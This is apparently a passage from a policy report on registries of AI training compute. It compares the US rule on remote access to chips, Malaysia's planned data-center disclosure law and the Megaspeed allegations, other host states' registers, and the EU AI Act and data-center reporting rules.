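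Companies could also gain approval in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), an October 2024 rule, had created a status that let approved data centers in specified countries receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. The Diffusion Rule built on it. Under the bureau's conditions for the widest version of the status, an approved company had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new country. A company from the favored countries could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside them.

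An exception for low processing performance served smaller buyers. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security limited each recipient to 26.9 million TPP a year and required notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more. The table converts these limits into H100s and shows how long the chips would take to complete a training run of 10^26 operations at 35% of peak performance.

| Limit | TPP | H100s, about | Time for a 10^26 run |
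|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment notice for small buyers, Diffusion Rule | 3.2 million | 200 | 45 years |
| Remote access, November 2026 rule | 12 million | 760 | 12 years |
| Yearly limit for small buyers, Diffusion Rule | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5 years |
| Country quota, Diffusion Rule | 790 million | 50,000 | 66 days |
| Large cluster, 2023 executive order | 1.6 billion | 100,000 | 33 days |

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which Morrison Foerster says had drawn protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The November rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the exception for small buyers, the data-center authorization and a control on model weights.

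The Diffusion Rule would have been a much better source for a registry than the November rule. BIS would have received license or notice data on most large shipments worldwide, and early warning when approved companies moved chips across borders. Under the November rule, a company in Japan or Norway can buy any number of H100s for its own use with no AI-specific report to BIS. But the Diffusion Rule met resistance from governments whose cooperation an international registry would need, and it never produced any records.

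### BIS's authority and past services

Companies may challenge the November rule by arguing that renting out a chip is not an export. BIS itself took that view for years. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the agency concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The agency reaffirmed this in 2014.

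WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that BIS now appears to claim wider authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because it regulates a service that foreign companies provide. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new statute. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026).

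BIS calls the new duty "a logical extension of existing controls". Its regulations already required a license to send advanced chips to any country if they were for a company headquartered in China. They also define a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in an item's end use, even if the item stays where it is. On this view, BIS regulates what happens to American hardware, not the service. The argument seems strong for new shipments, to which BIS can attach conditions, but weaker for an operator that bought its chips years ago and takes on a new customer.

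The more heated dispute is about past deployments. BIS maintains that its October 2023 rule already prohibited using chips in third countries to provide computing power to Chinese companies. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention such services, and that BIS said in 2025 it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited these services. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable".

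This position may discourage the disclosures that BIS wants. An operator that applies for a license before February 17 reveals that it has been renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, which BIS regards as a violation dating back to 2023. Its lawyers may advise it to end the service quietly instead. The customer would then lose access, as BIS intends, but BIS would have no record of what the customer had trained.

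The rule's origins also raise doubts about how long it will last. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as evidence that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

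### Who could see the records

The Export Control Reform Act generally bars BIS from making license applications and required reports public unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that disclosure is in the national interest. A registry open to many governments would probably need such a finding or a new law. The Defense Production Act would similarly have required a presidential determination to disclose the developers' reports of 2024.

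BIS's summary of the rule contains no commitment to share the file with the five host states, and they appear to want it. On December 1, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for a list of chip buyers and told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). BIS has warned that it may impose import restrictions or new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export-control system. A host state will struggle to find evasion without the buyers' names, so the United States has a practical reason to share at least the entries that concern each country.

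Sharing the file with China would be much harder. The file exists to deny Chinese companies computing power, and its most valuable entries identify the intermediaries through which they obtain it. If Chinese officials could read those entries, they could tell companies which suppliers had drawn attention and how close each customer was to the limit. Chinese customers also have a strong reason to conceal their ownership, since disclosing it can lead to refusal of service, and this makes the records less reliable for any other purpose.

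China would not see comparable facts about American companies either. The duty covers exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover an American developer's runs at home, and it does not appear to apply even to a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. China would therefore be asked to trust a register that mainly records its own companies' activity.

More limited exchanges could avoid some of these problems. BIS could publish total TPP for each country without naming buyers, or it could check a host state's list of importers against its own records without sharing those records. With only a yes or no for each name, the host state would still learn which importers had failed to declare.

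The United States already shares some export data with other governments. Part 743 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations, as published before the November rule, requires exporters to report certain shipments for the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that exchange information on exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Another section requires reports on high-performance computers so that officials can check them after delivery. The Wassenaar system works among countries that export such goods and want to share information about buyers. Neither China nor any of the five countries where the November rule requires a license is a member.

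## Malaysia's planned disclosure law and the registers of other host states

On November 12, 2026, a week before the US rule on rented chips took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that the law would require data centers to report on their operations. The US rule gives officials in Washington records of chip shipments to Malaysia, and under Johari's plan Malaysia would start keeping its own records.

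### What operators would report

Operators would declare how much electricity they use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs) they import, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). Companies train most AI models on GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100. Johari added that the government needs to know where each data center is and who is behind its operator and its hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. The government has approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 have begun operating. Johari wants oversight to continue after approval.

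Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes a narrower duty, which would apply to companies planning to build data centers. A duty on applicants alone would leave out the 55 sites already running, at least until they expanded, but it would be easier to introduce. The Vibes' *Govt to roll out national data centre framework by Oct* explains that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) already approves all new and expanded data center investments, so it could presumably ask for chip numbers on its application forms.

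Later in November, Johari narrowed the plan, telling The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, in a written reply that operators would declare only GPUs under US export controls (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026). The Digital Ministry is drafting the bill and expects to bring it to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

This limit would let another government decide which chips Malaysia counts. If Washington relaxed its controls on a chip, operators could stop reporting it, and Malaysia's total would fall even if no chips had left the country. Chips that a Chinese company designed and made without American technology would not be recorded, so a developer could use them for a large training run in Malaysia without adding an entry to the register.

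The number of GPUs is a poor measure of computing power. US export controls cover both Nvidia's A100 and its H100, but ten thousand A100s have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 50 million, and ten thousand H100s about 158 million. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports, citing the technology site Tom's Hardware, that Johari did not say whether operators would have to give chip models and serial numbers. Without the chip models, an international registry could not convert Malaysia's figures into computing power.

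Johari also expects to collect customer information "on an ongoing basis" under the new requirements. When he wrote his reply, the ministry did not yet have details from operators about their China-based customers. The Malaysian register would therefore list chips and some customer information, but the plan does not cover training runs.

### The permit rule of July 2025

Malaysia already controls exports of these chips. Section 12 of its Strategic Trade Act 2010 applies to goods that are not on the official control list. A company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting such goods if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse them. On July 14, 2025, the trade ministry, MITI, used this section to require a permit for every export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin (MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit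 of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025)). The ministry presented the permits as a way to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the control list. According to Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, the rule is Directive No. 1/2025 and also covers related technologies.

Malaysia's permits record chips leaving the country, but an inventory also needs records of chips arriving, which Malaysia now lacks and the planned import figures would supply. If a tenant brought 10,000 chips into a building and later obtained permits to ship 2,000 of them abroad, 8,000 should remain, and officials could go and count them. The import figures would still omit chips that arrived before the reporting requirement began, and they would not show which building held a chip after one tenant had sold it to another.

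Johari told reporters that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. He said the Digital Ministry was studying whether it could use existing laws against re-exports of US-restricted chips. Re-exporting such chips without a permit after July 14, 2025 would already seem to break the permit rule. The ministry may be thinking of earlier shipments, or it may doubt that Section 12, which depends on what the exporter knew, can support a permit requirement for every shipment.

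### The allegations about Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

Johari spoke amid allegations about Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud computing company, and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) summarizes the allegations. Reuters reported that US officials had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted AI chips to China. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a data center that the Malaysian company YTL owns in the southern state of Johor.

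YTL Power said reports that its data centers had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers were "completely untrue". Megaspeed said it took its obligations under US export law extremely seriously and would work constructively with the US government. Malaysian agencies were still checking the facts in late November.

The allegations concern two acts, the diversion of chips and Alibaba's use of chips that stayed in Johor. Officials could detect diversion by comparing import records, permits and an on-site count of the chips. All three would look normal if Alibaba used chips in Johor, and only a customer record could show that use. It is also unclear whether such use would break Malaysian law. Johari said on November 12 that the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, because he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought GPUs for its own use in data centers.

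On November 13, the ministry said it had never cleared either company and was working with customs officers to find out whether any of their chips had been re-exported (AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026)). BIS then added seven companies in the region to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and another Malaysian company, MSFusion. On November 24, The Business Times reported that MIDA would advise all data center operators in Malaysia not to host, lease space to or serve them.

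In its statement that day, the ministry used MIDA's records to establish that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary was neither an operator nor a tenant of any data center in Malaysia. MIDA therefore appears to already hold some information on tenants, although the ministry lacked details about customers from China.

Company filings in the same report show how hard it would be to keep such a file accurate. Megaspeed listed MSFusion as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 MSFusion's only shareholder was WFCT Cayman Holdings. A registry that recorded the owner only when the site opened would now be wrong. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, provided financing to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its IT equipment as collateral. A registry field for the ultimate parent would not show this connection, because Apex is a lender rather than an owner.

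### What a colocation operator can report

YTL describes its business in Johor as colocation and says the US rule does not affect it. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that colocation operators "may have limited visibility over the ultimate users of the computing capacity". He found the ministry's lack of customer data understandable, since no law had required operators to disclose it and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

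Parliament can write a statute that overrides confidentiality agreements, but an operator can report only the facts it has. Royce Tan proposed a secure and confidential reporting channel that would let the authorities identify affected facilities without exposing commercially sensitive information. This would help an operator that knows its tenant's customers and fears losing business if it names them, but an operator that knows only the tenant's name and electricity use would have little to report.

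Malaysia could solve this by placing the duty on tenants as well. In the arrangement that the New York Times alleged, YTL could have reported Speedmatrix's name, but Speedmatrix would have had to report any use by Alibaba. Johari's wording does not clearly cover a company in Speedmatrix's alleged role. He mentioned operators and hyperscalers, and a business that installs chips in someone else's building and rents them out may be neither. Read literally, a duty on operators to declare the GPUs they import would also let many colocation operators report zero, because their tenants import the chips.

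Officials can also visit the sites. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) links to a report in which the ministry says its verification visits to data centers that Speedmatrix occupied were part of regular monitoring. Those visits evidently did not settle whether chips had left the country, since the ministry was still asking customs officers about it in November.

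Inspectors could learn more from a visit if they had a list of serial numbers. If a tenth of the declared servers were missing, inspectors who checked 30 chosen at random from the list would have about a 96% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. Without serial numbers, a tenant could show inspectors the same machines at two different buildings. Even with a perfect count, inspectors could not identify a customer who logs in from abroad.

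### Electricity as a check on chip numbers

The Malaysian government already receives data center electricity figures from the national utility, Tenaga Nasional. These figures are valuable as a check because the utility has no obvious reason to hide a tenant's chips. The previous trade minister told Parliament that 19 data centers were using 434.5 megawatts in December 2024 (The Star, *Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts, says Tengku Zafrul*, 2025). Their combined capacity was about 2,350 megawatts, nearly all of it in Johor.

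Neither a data center's capacity nor the demand its operator declares is a good guide to what is inside the building. w.media's *Data centers in Malaysia consume 50% of declared demand; risks stranded assets* (2025) gives Energy Commission figures for June 2025, when data centers drew 603 megawatts, about 47% of their declared maximum. The commission suspected that some applications were speculative. The government has since required data centers to meet 85% of their declared maximum and to declare demand year by year (w.media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent 'phantom' power demand by data centers* (2026)). Johari also said that an operator that books 100 megawatts and uses 50 will pay for all 100.

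These rules should make declarations more realistic, but officials would have to rely on metered electricity use to check on chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a site that declared 10,000 would draw about 14 megawatts when busy. If the meter showed 1 megawatt, officials would have good reason to ask where the chips were. If a tenant removed 2,000 chips, consumption would fall by 2.8 megawatts, a fifth of the total, which might stand out in a building with one tenant. In a building that draws 100 megawatts for many tenants, the same drop would be under 3% and could easily pass as ordinary variation.

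A normal power reading is also ambiguous. If a newer chip drew 2 kilowatts, 14 megawatts would correspond to 7,000 chips instead of 10,000, but those 7,000 could have more total computing power. A half-idle hall with more chips could produce the same reading. In *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, Tom's Hardware grants that the idea has merit but objects that chips' actual power draw varies and that the plan lacks physical audits. The Vanguard USA quotes the site as saying it is "virtually impossible" to determine the number of chips from power use alone. The objection is valid for exact counts, but inspectors can still use electricity figures to decide which sites to visit first.

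### What other host states collect

Singapore passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026, a month before Johari's announcement, and its purposes are resilience and energy efficiency. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the regulator, will license three groups, according to MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), published by the country's digital ministry:

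- operators of data centers with at least 3 megawatts of capacity for IT equipment, who must meet energy-efficiency requirements;
- operators of colocation and cloud data centers of at least 10 megawatts, who must also manage security risks and report disruptions;
- cloud providers that earn at least S$100 million a year on average from users in Singapore.

Breaches can bring fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of the licensee's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher (CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*). A licensed data center operator must inform IMDA within seven days of learning that someone has become a 5% controller of its business (Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026)). Such a rule would have kept the ownership record of a company like MSFusion current if it had been a licensee. Operators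 must also report, usually once a year, on their compliance with the law and their license conditions. These provisions do not require them to list chips, customers or training runs.

The bill may offer an answer to the problem of colocation. Once the government sets energy efficiency standards for IT equipment, the operator is responsible for the efficiency of the equipment in its building, including what customers install. An operator could hardly meet this duty without learning which machines its customers use. However, when IMDA asks a company for information to establish whether its building counts as a data center, the company may withhold anything that a contract obliges it to keep confidential. If Malaysia copied that exception into its disclosure duty, operators could probably withhold most of the customer data.

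Singapore's 3-megawatt threshold is high for tracking chips, since a site of that size could power over 2,000 H100s, nearly three times the number that triggers the US license duty. Singapore Customs could supply a record of chip shipments, because it expects traders to state the brand, model, supplier and end use of goods when they apply for permits (*Advisory*, 2025). Earlier that year, it had only encouraged companies to check their customers and end users (*Circular 01/2025*, 2025). A registry would therefore need model numbers from customs and addresses from IMDA.

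Norway and the United Kingdom also treat data centers as infrastructure. Norway's Electronic Communications Act, in force since January 1, 2025, requires data center operators to register with Nkom, the national communications authority. The British government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. As introduced, the bill would classify data centers as an essential service if they have at least 1 megawatt of IT capacity, or at least 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for itself. Operators would have to protect their systems, report serious incidents and notify the regulator that they meet the threshold. One megawatt powers roughly 700 H100s, so the bill would cover sites down to about the size that the US rule covers. Neither the Norwegian act nor the British bill requires operators to declare their AI chips.

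South Korea regulates the developer instead. Under its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, developers must assess and reduce the risks of any AI system that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP and meets some further conditions, and must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The duty extends to foreign developers whose systems affect Korean users, so it depends more on where a system is used than on where it was trained. If a foreign developer rented chips near Seoul to train a model that it never offered in South Korea, the act would not require the data center's operator to tell the ministry.

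Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no compute threshold or penalties and relies on companies to cooperate with the government. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. In the Gulf, the US Commerce Department attached reporting requirements when it approved chip sales to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia in November 2025, but those reports go to Washington, not to the host states.

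| Country | Who reports | To which body | Kind of record | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, planned law | Data center operators | Not settled; the Digital Ministry is drafting the bill | Chip inventory, with some customer data | GPUs under US export control | Bill expected in 2027 |
| Malaysia, permits | Exporters and shippers | Trade ministry (MITI) | Chips leaving the country | High-performance AI chips of US origin | In force since July 2025 |
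| Singapore, licenses | Data center operators and large cloud providers | IMDA | Sites and their owners; no chips, customers or runs | 3 MW; 10 MW; S$100 million revenue | Passed October 2026 |
| Singapore, customs | Traders | Singapore Customs | Shipments, with model and end use | None in compute | In force |
| Norway | Data center operators | Nkom | Sites; no chips or runs | None in compute | In force since January 2025 |
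| United Kingdom | Data center operators | Ofcom, the communications regulator, with the technology ministry | Sites and incidents; no chips or runs | 1 MW; 10 MW for a company's own use | Bill introduced November 2025 |
| South Korea | AI developers | Ministry of Science and ICT | Safety report triggered by the size of a run | 10^26 FLOP, plus other conditions | In force since January 2026 |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Approved chip buyers | US Commerce Department | Conditions of US approvals | Set in each approval | Approved November 2025 |

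Singapore, Norway and Britain would give a registry a list of buildings, and South Korea would give it a list of models. Only Malaysia plans to record how many AI chips each site receives, which a registry would need to know to check whether a declared training run was possible at that site.

### What Malaysia gains and risks

Malaysia's clearest gain is in its dealings with Washington, since BIS has threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion. Johari offered to confirm facts for the US authorities and show them where the data centers using the chips are. His ministry could base its answers on the new file. This motive also explains the plan's scope. American officials want to know whether controlled chips are still in Malaysia and who uses them, so Malaysia has little reason to ask what anyone has trained.

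Malaysia's disclosures would also be useful at home. The government has to plan power stations for data centers that may never use all the power they reserve. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, is concerned that no rule now requires a data center to notify anyone if a flood damages it.

The government has to weigh this against a large share of the country's investment. Data centers accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), or 35.2%, of the investments the government approved between January and September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom* (2026) reports that demand from data centers helped the service sector grow by 5.9% in the second quarter. Projects that depend on Chinese demand are particularly exposed to the American restrictions, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026).

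Investors move when a host state tightens its rules, and Malaysia has benefited. Singapore banned new large data centers from 2019 to 2022, and *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (Vichyanond, 2026) credits the ban with helping to bring investment to Malaysia. In October 2026, Singaporean members of parliament asked whether their country's new licenses would drive investment to regional rivals (The Straits Times, *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*). But a construction ban is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a disclosure requirement. Royce Tan expects Malaysia's new regulations to bring more scrutiny and perhaps delay some projects, without fundamentally changing demand for data centers there.

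Not knowing the tenants also carries risks. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne Data Centers cut its ties with Speedmatrix after the US blacklisted it. The US rule also makes a Malaysian register less likely to drive customers away. A Chinese company that wants to rent more than 12 million TPP of American chips now needs a licensed supplier whichever foreign country it rents in, so it would gain little by moving from Johor to a host state without a register. The customers most likely to leave because of the register are those who rent less than the US limit and want privacy.

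## The European Union's two registers: models and data centers

The European Union collects information about large AI models and data centers under two laws with different aims. The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, of the most powerful models they offer in Europe. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires data center operators to report each year on their electricity, water and equipment. The Commission holds both sets of information but could not use them to work out where a developer trained a particular model.

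### The register of models

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks) with "systemic risk". *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes two ways for a model to enter this class. The act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

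A developer can contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification, so the Commission gets a report even on a model that it later exempts. If the Commission keeps a model in the class, the developer must wait six months and bring new evidence before asking for a reassessment.

The developer has two weeks to notify, according to the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 52*. The period starts when the model crosses the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will". According to the act's preamble, developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends. A developer that read the rule narrowly and waited until the model crossed the threshold could notify quite late. On the assumptions used earlier, 50,000 H100s pass 10^25 FLOP in under seven days, and two weeks later they would have reached about 3 × 10^25.

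The notification itself need only contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. Most of the facts a registry would want are in the technical documentation that developers must prepare and give to the Commission's AI Office on request. Annex XI of the act lists its contents, which include:

- the model's design and number of parameters;
- the training methods and the origin of the data;
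- the number of FLOP, the training time and the known or estimated energy use;
- for models with systemic risk, the results of safety tests.

The annex does not require developers to report the data center's location, the cloud provider or the number of chips. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint an EU representative before it puts a model on the market. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that this representative holds copies of the documentation and deals with the authorities.

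The public will see much less. *Article 52 Procedure* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. The act does not specify what the list must include about each model, so the Commission could comply by publishing only the models' names.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until a year later. It can now demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving incorrect or misleading information. It does not appear to have fined any developer in the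 first four months of enforcement. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can check a developer's report more thoroughly than BIS could have under its 2024 proposals. But it must request documents from the developer, and the act gives it no right to enter the data center. Testing a finished model shows what the model can do but gives only weak clues about how much computation went into it, so it would be hard to catch a developer that declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of twice that size.

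A model with no entry is easier to find. Companies advertise the models they sell, and researchers measure their performance, so the Commission is likely to learn of a powerful model on the European market even if the developer has not notified it. The Commission can then designate the model without a notification. A model that a company keeps for its own use does not get comparable publicity.

### The register of data centers

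The data center register covers sites whose computers, storage and network equipment have a combined rated power of at least 500 kilowatts. That is enough for roughly 350 H100s, about half the number that triggers the US license requirement. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) required operators to file their first reports by September 15, 2024, and has set a deadline of May 15 each year since. Each report covers the previous calendar year, and a company with several sites must report on each one separately.

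If a member state has its own reporting scheme, operators file through it. Otherwise they enter the data directly in the European database. The main fields are:

- the name and contact details of the owner and the operator;
- the municipality, the type of data center and the date it opened;
- the floor area and the rated power of the equipment;
- total energy use, energy use by the computing equipment, water use, reused heat and renewable energy;
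- the computing capacity of the servers, the storage capacity and the volume of data traffic.

Data center operators measure server capacity with a performance rating for ordinary servers, which they may take from a table of values for central processors. Most of the computing power in an AI server is in its GPUs, so the rating is probably a poor basis for a chip inventory or for estimating how much training a site could do. Operators have to report it only for servers installed after the regulation took effect in June 2024.

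The regulation distinguishes enterprise centers, which serve only the company that runs them, from colocation centers and from "co-hosting" centers, where the operator also supplies the machines. A registry could use this classification to predict whether an operator knows what equipment its building holds. The regulation suggests that colocation operators collect figures from their tenants through "an anonymous internal reporting mechanism", which would let them add up the servers in a building without learning which tenant owned them. This reasonably protects customers in an energy survey, but it removes the name that would connect a site to a developer.

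Each member state can see the data center reports from its own territory, and the European Commission can see all of them. Both must keep the figures for individual centers confidential. The Commission publishes totals for each country and for the EU, such as the number of centers and their energy use, on an online dashboard. Averages for a type or size of center appear only if the group has at least three centers.

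The directive separately requires operators to publish many of the same facts about their own centers, except for trade secrets, but few seem to do so. TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* reports that the Netherlands had 186 data centers above the threshold in late 2025, of which only 44 had public figures for electricity and 47 for water. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), journalists asked all 27 member states for the full set of indicators. TechRadar says many refused because they considered the data confidential or did not have it. The second reason is surprising, since the regulation gives every state access to the entries from its own territory. Lighthouse Reports has filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information.

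More of the database may soon become public. On September 21, 2026, the Commission proposed that the database generate a label for each center, grading its energy and water efficiency from A to G (National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026)). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had two months to object. The first labels are expected in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Operators of unfinished centers could submit projections voluntarily, which might give early notice of new sites, but the labels would not cover chips or tenants.

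### What the first round produced

The European Commission's *First Technical Report* (2025), a consultants' assessment of the first round of reports, counted 770 reporting data centers, about 35% of the EU total. Six member states had no reports, and another five had fewer than three each. Austria had reports from 11 of an estimated 47 centers, Bulgaria from 3 of 30, and Czechia from none of 50.

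The 35% is an estimate, because the EU had no complete list of the centers that should have reported. The consultants took their totals mainly from Data Centre Map, a commercial directory in which operators submit most of the entries. German law also requires reports from smaller centers, down to 300 kilowatts, and the consultants kept these in their analysis. The share among centers that EU law requires to report may therefore be somewhat lower.

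Many of the figures were also unreliable. The average reported power rating for computing equipment was 17,075 kilowatts, but the equipment's average energy use was 15.5 million kilowatt-hours a year. That is equivalent to a constant draw of about 1,760 kilowatts, or a tenth of the rated power. The medians imply nearly half, which is much more plausible, so a few operators probably entered watts as kilowatts or made a similar mistake. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which worked on the study, said some operators reported more energy use by their computers than by the whole building (Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*). He wants the system to flag impossible values as soon as an operator enters them.

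Some of these problems should fade, and Hinterholzer expects better participation and data in later rounds. In the first round, operators had only four months between the regulation's publication and the deadline, and they had to report on 2023, when many were not yet measuring the required quantities. Colocation will probably remain a problem, mainly for data on the computing equipment. Hinterholzer says electricity and water figures are easier to obtain.

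It is hard to judge how much the missing reports would matter to a registry of training runs, because the 35% counts buildings regardless of size. A company's 600-kilowatt server room has the same weight as a 70-megawatt site that could hold 50,000 H100s. The consultants had expected gaps among the smaller company-run centers, which matter little to such a registry, but the 35% does not show whether any of the largest sites were missing.

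### Registration by market and by territory

The AI Act covers developers based on where they sell their models, while the data center rules cover operators based on where they build. The difference matters most when a developer trains a model in the EU but never sells it there.

If an American company rented 50,000 H100s in Finland for 66 days, completed a run of 10^26 FLOP, and offered the model only to customers in the United States, it would not have to notify the Commission. The duty falls on a "provider", which the AI Act's definitions, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure*, describe as a company that puts a model on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. Internal use can sometimes count, for example if the company relies on the model to run a service that it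 sells to Europeans, but this company has no European customers.

The Finnish operator would have to file its annual report. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the run would use about 110 million kilowatt-hours, more than five times what the average center in the first round used in a year. The report would therefore show a very large site, but it would not name the developer or mention a training run. If the run began in January 2026, the report would be due sixteen months later, in May 2027.

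If the company instead trains the same model in Virginia and sells it in France, it must notify the Commission, appoint a European representative and document the run's FLOP, duration and energy use. The data center database will not include the site, because it is outside the EU. The Commission would thus be entitled to more information about an American training run than any US federal agency now requires. It has this reach because a foreign developer can avoid these duties only by staying out of the European market.

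A model trained in Finland and sold in France would lead to entries in both registers, but officials could not match the entries unless the developer also operated the data center and used the same company name in both.

| Case | Model register | Data center database |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Finland, sold only in the US | No entry | The site and its yearly energy use |
| Trained in Virginia, sold in France | Developer, model and FLOP; no site | No entry |
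| Trained in Finland, sold in France | Developer, model and FLOP; no site | The site and its yearly energy use; no developer |

Registering models by market suits a government that wants to protect its own public, since it covers every model sold there, wherever the developer trained it. If other large markets copied the rule, a developer would have to report the same model to several governments, which could then compare the figures. But those governments would have no record of a powerful model that a company trained and kept to itself. Only a host state can require a report on such a training run, and the EU currently asks the data centers it hosts to report their electricity use instead.

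### What it would take to link the files

The simplest change would be to the rules on models. The Commission can amend Annex XI to reflect technological developments unless Parliament or the Council objects. It could try to add the data center, the dates of the run and the number of chips to the facts that developers must document. Lawyers might dispute whether requiring the location reflects a technological development. Until developers have to give the location, the Commission could ask for it during an investigation.

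If each data center had an identifier that developers could quote, the Commission could find the site without collecting tenants' names from operators. Energy use would then be a useful check, because it is one of the few quantities recorded for both models and data centers. A developer that documented a run of 110 million kilowatt-hours at a site that reported 20 million for the year would have to explain the difference. The comparison would be rough, since a run may extend over two calendar years and the developer may leave out cooling.

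Adding tenants and AI chips to the data center database would be harder. The Commission wrote the regulation under an energy efficiency directive, and the names of an operator's customers have little to do with energy efficiency, so the change would probably need a new legal basis. The confidentiality rules may also be an obstacle, because operators supplied their figures for sustainability ratings and could object if the AI Office used them to supervise developers.

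Neither change would cover the first case in the table, a model that never reaches the European market. To cover it, the EU would need a new rule requiring developers or cloud providers to report large training runs on its territory, whatever happened to the model afterward.

The Commission published the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which seems an obvious place for such a duty, on June 3, 2026, to address a shortage of computing capacity and the EU's dependence on foreign cloud providers (European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026)). According to the preamble, published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission would monitor available computing capacity and demand to measure the shortfall. Member states would apply the existing energy indicators to data centers in "acceleration zones", areas with faster permits. This could produce better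 totals for the EU's computing power, but the preamble's provisions on data centers do not mention a record of who trains models there.

One part of the proposal would be useful to anyone designing inspections. Cloud companies that wanted to sell more sensitive services to public bodies would have to let independent auditors see their data and visit their premises. The auditors would look for exposure to foreign control and would have no reason to count training runs, but the Commission evidently thinks cloud companies will accept visits in return for public contracts.

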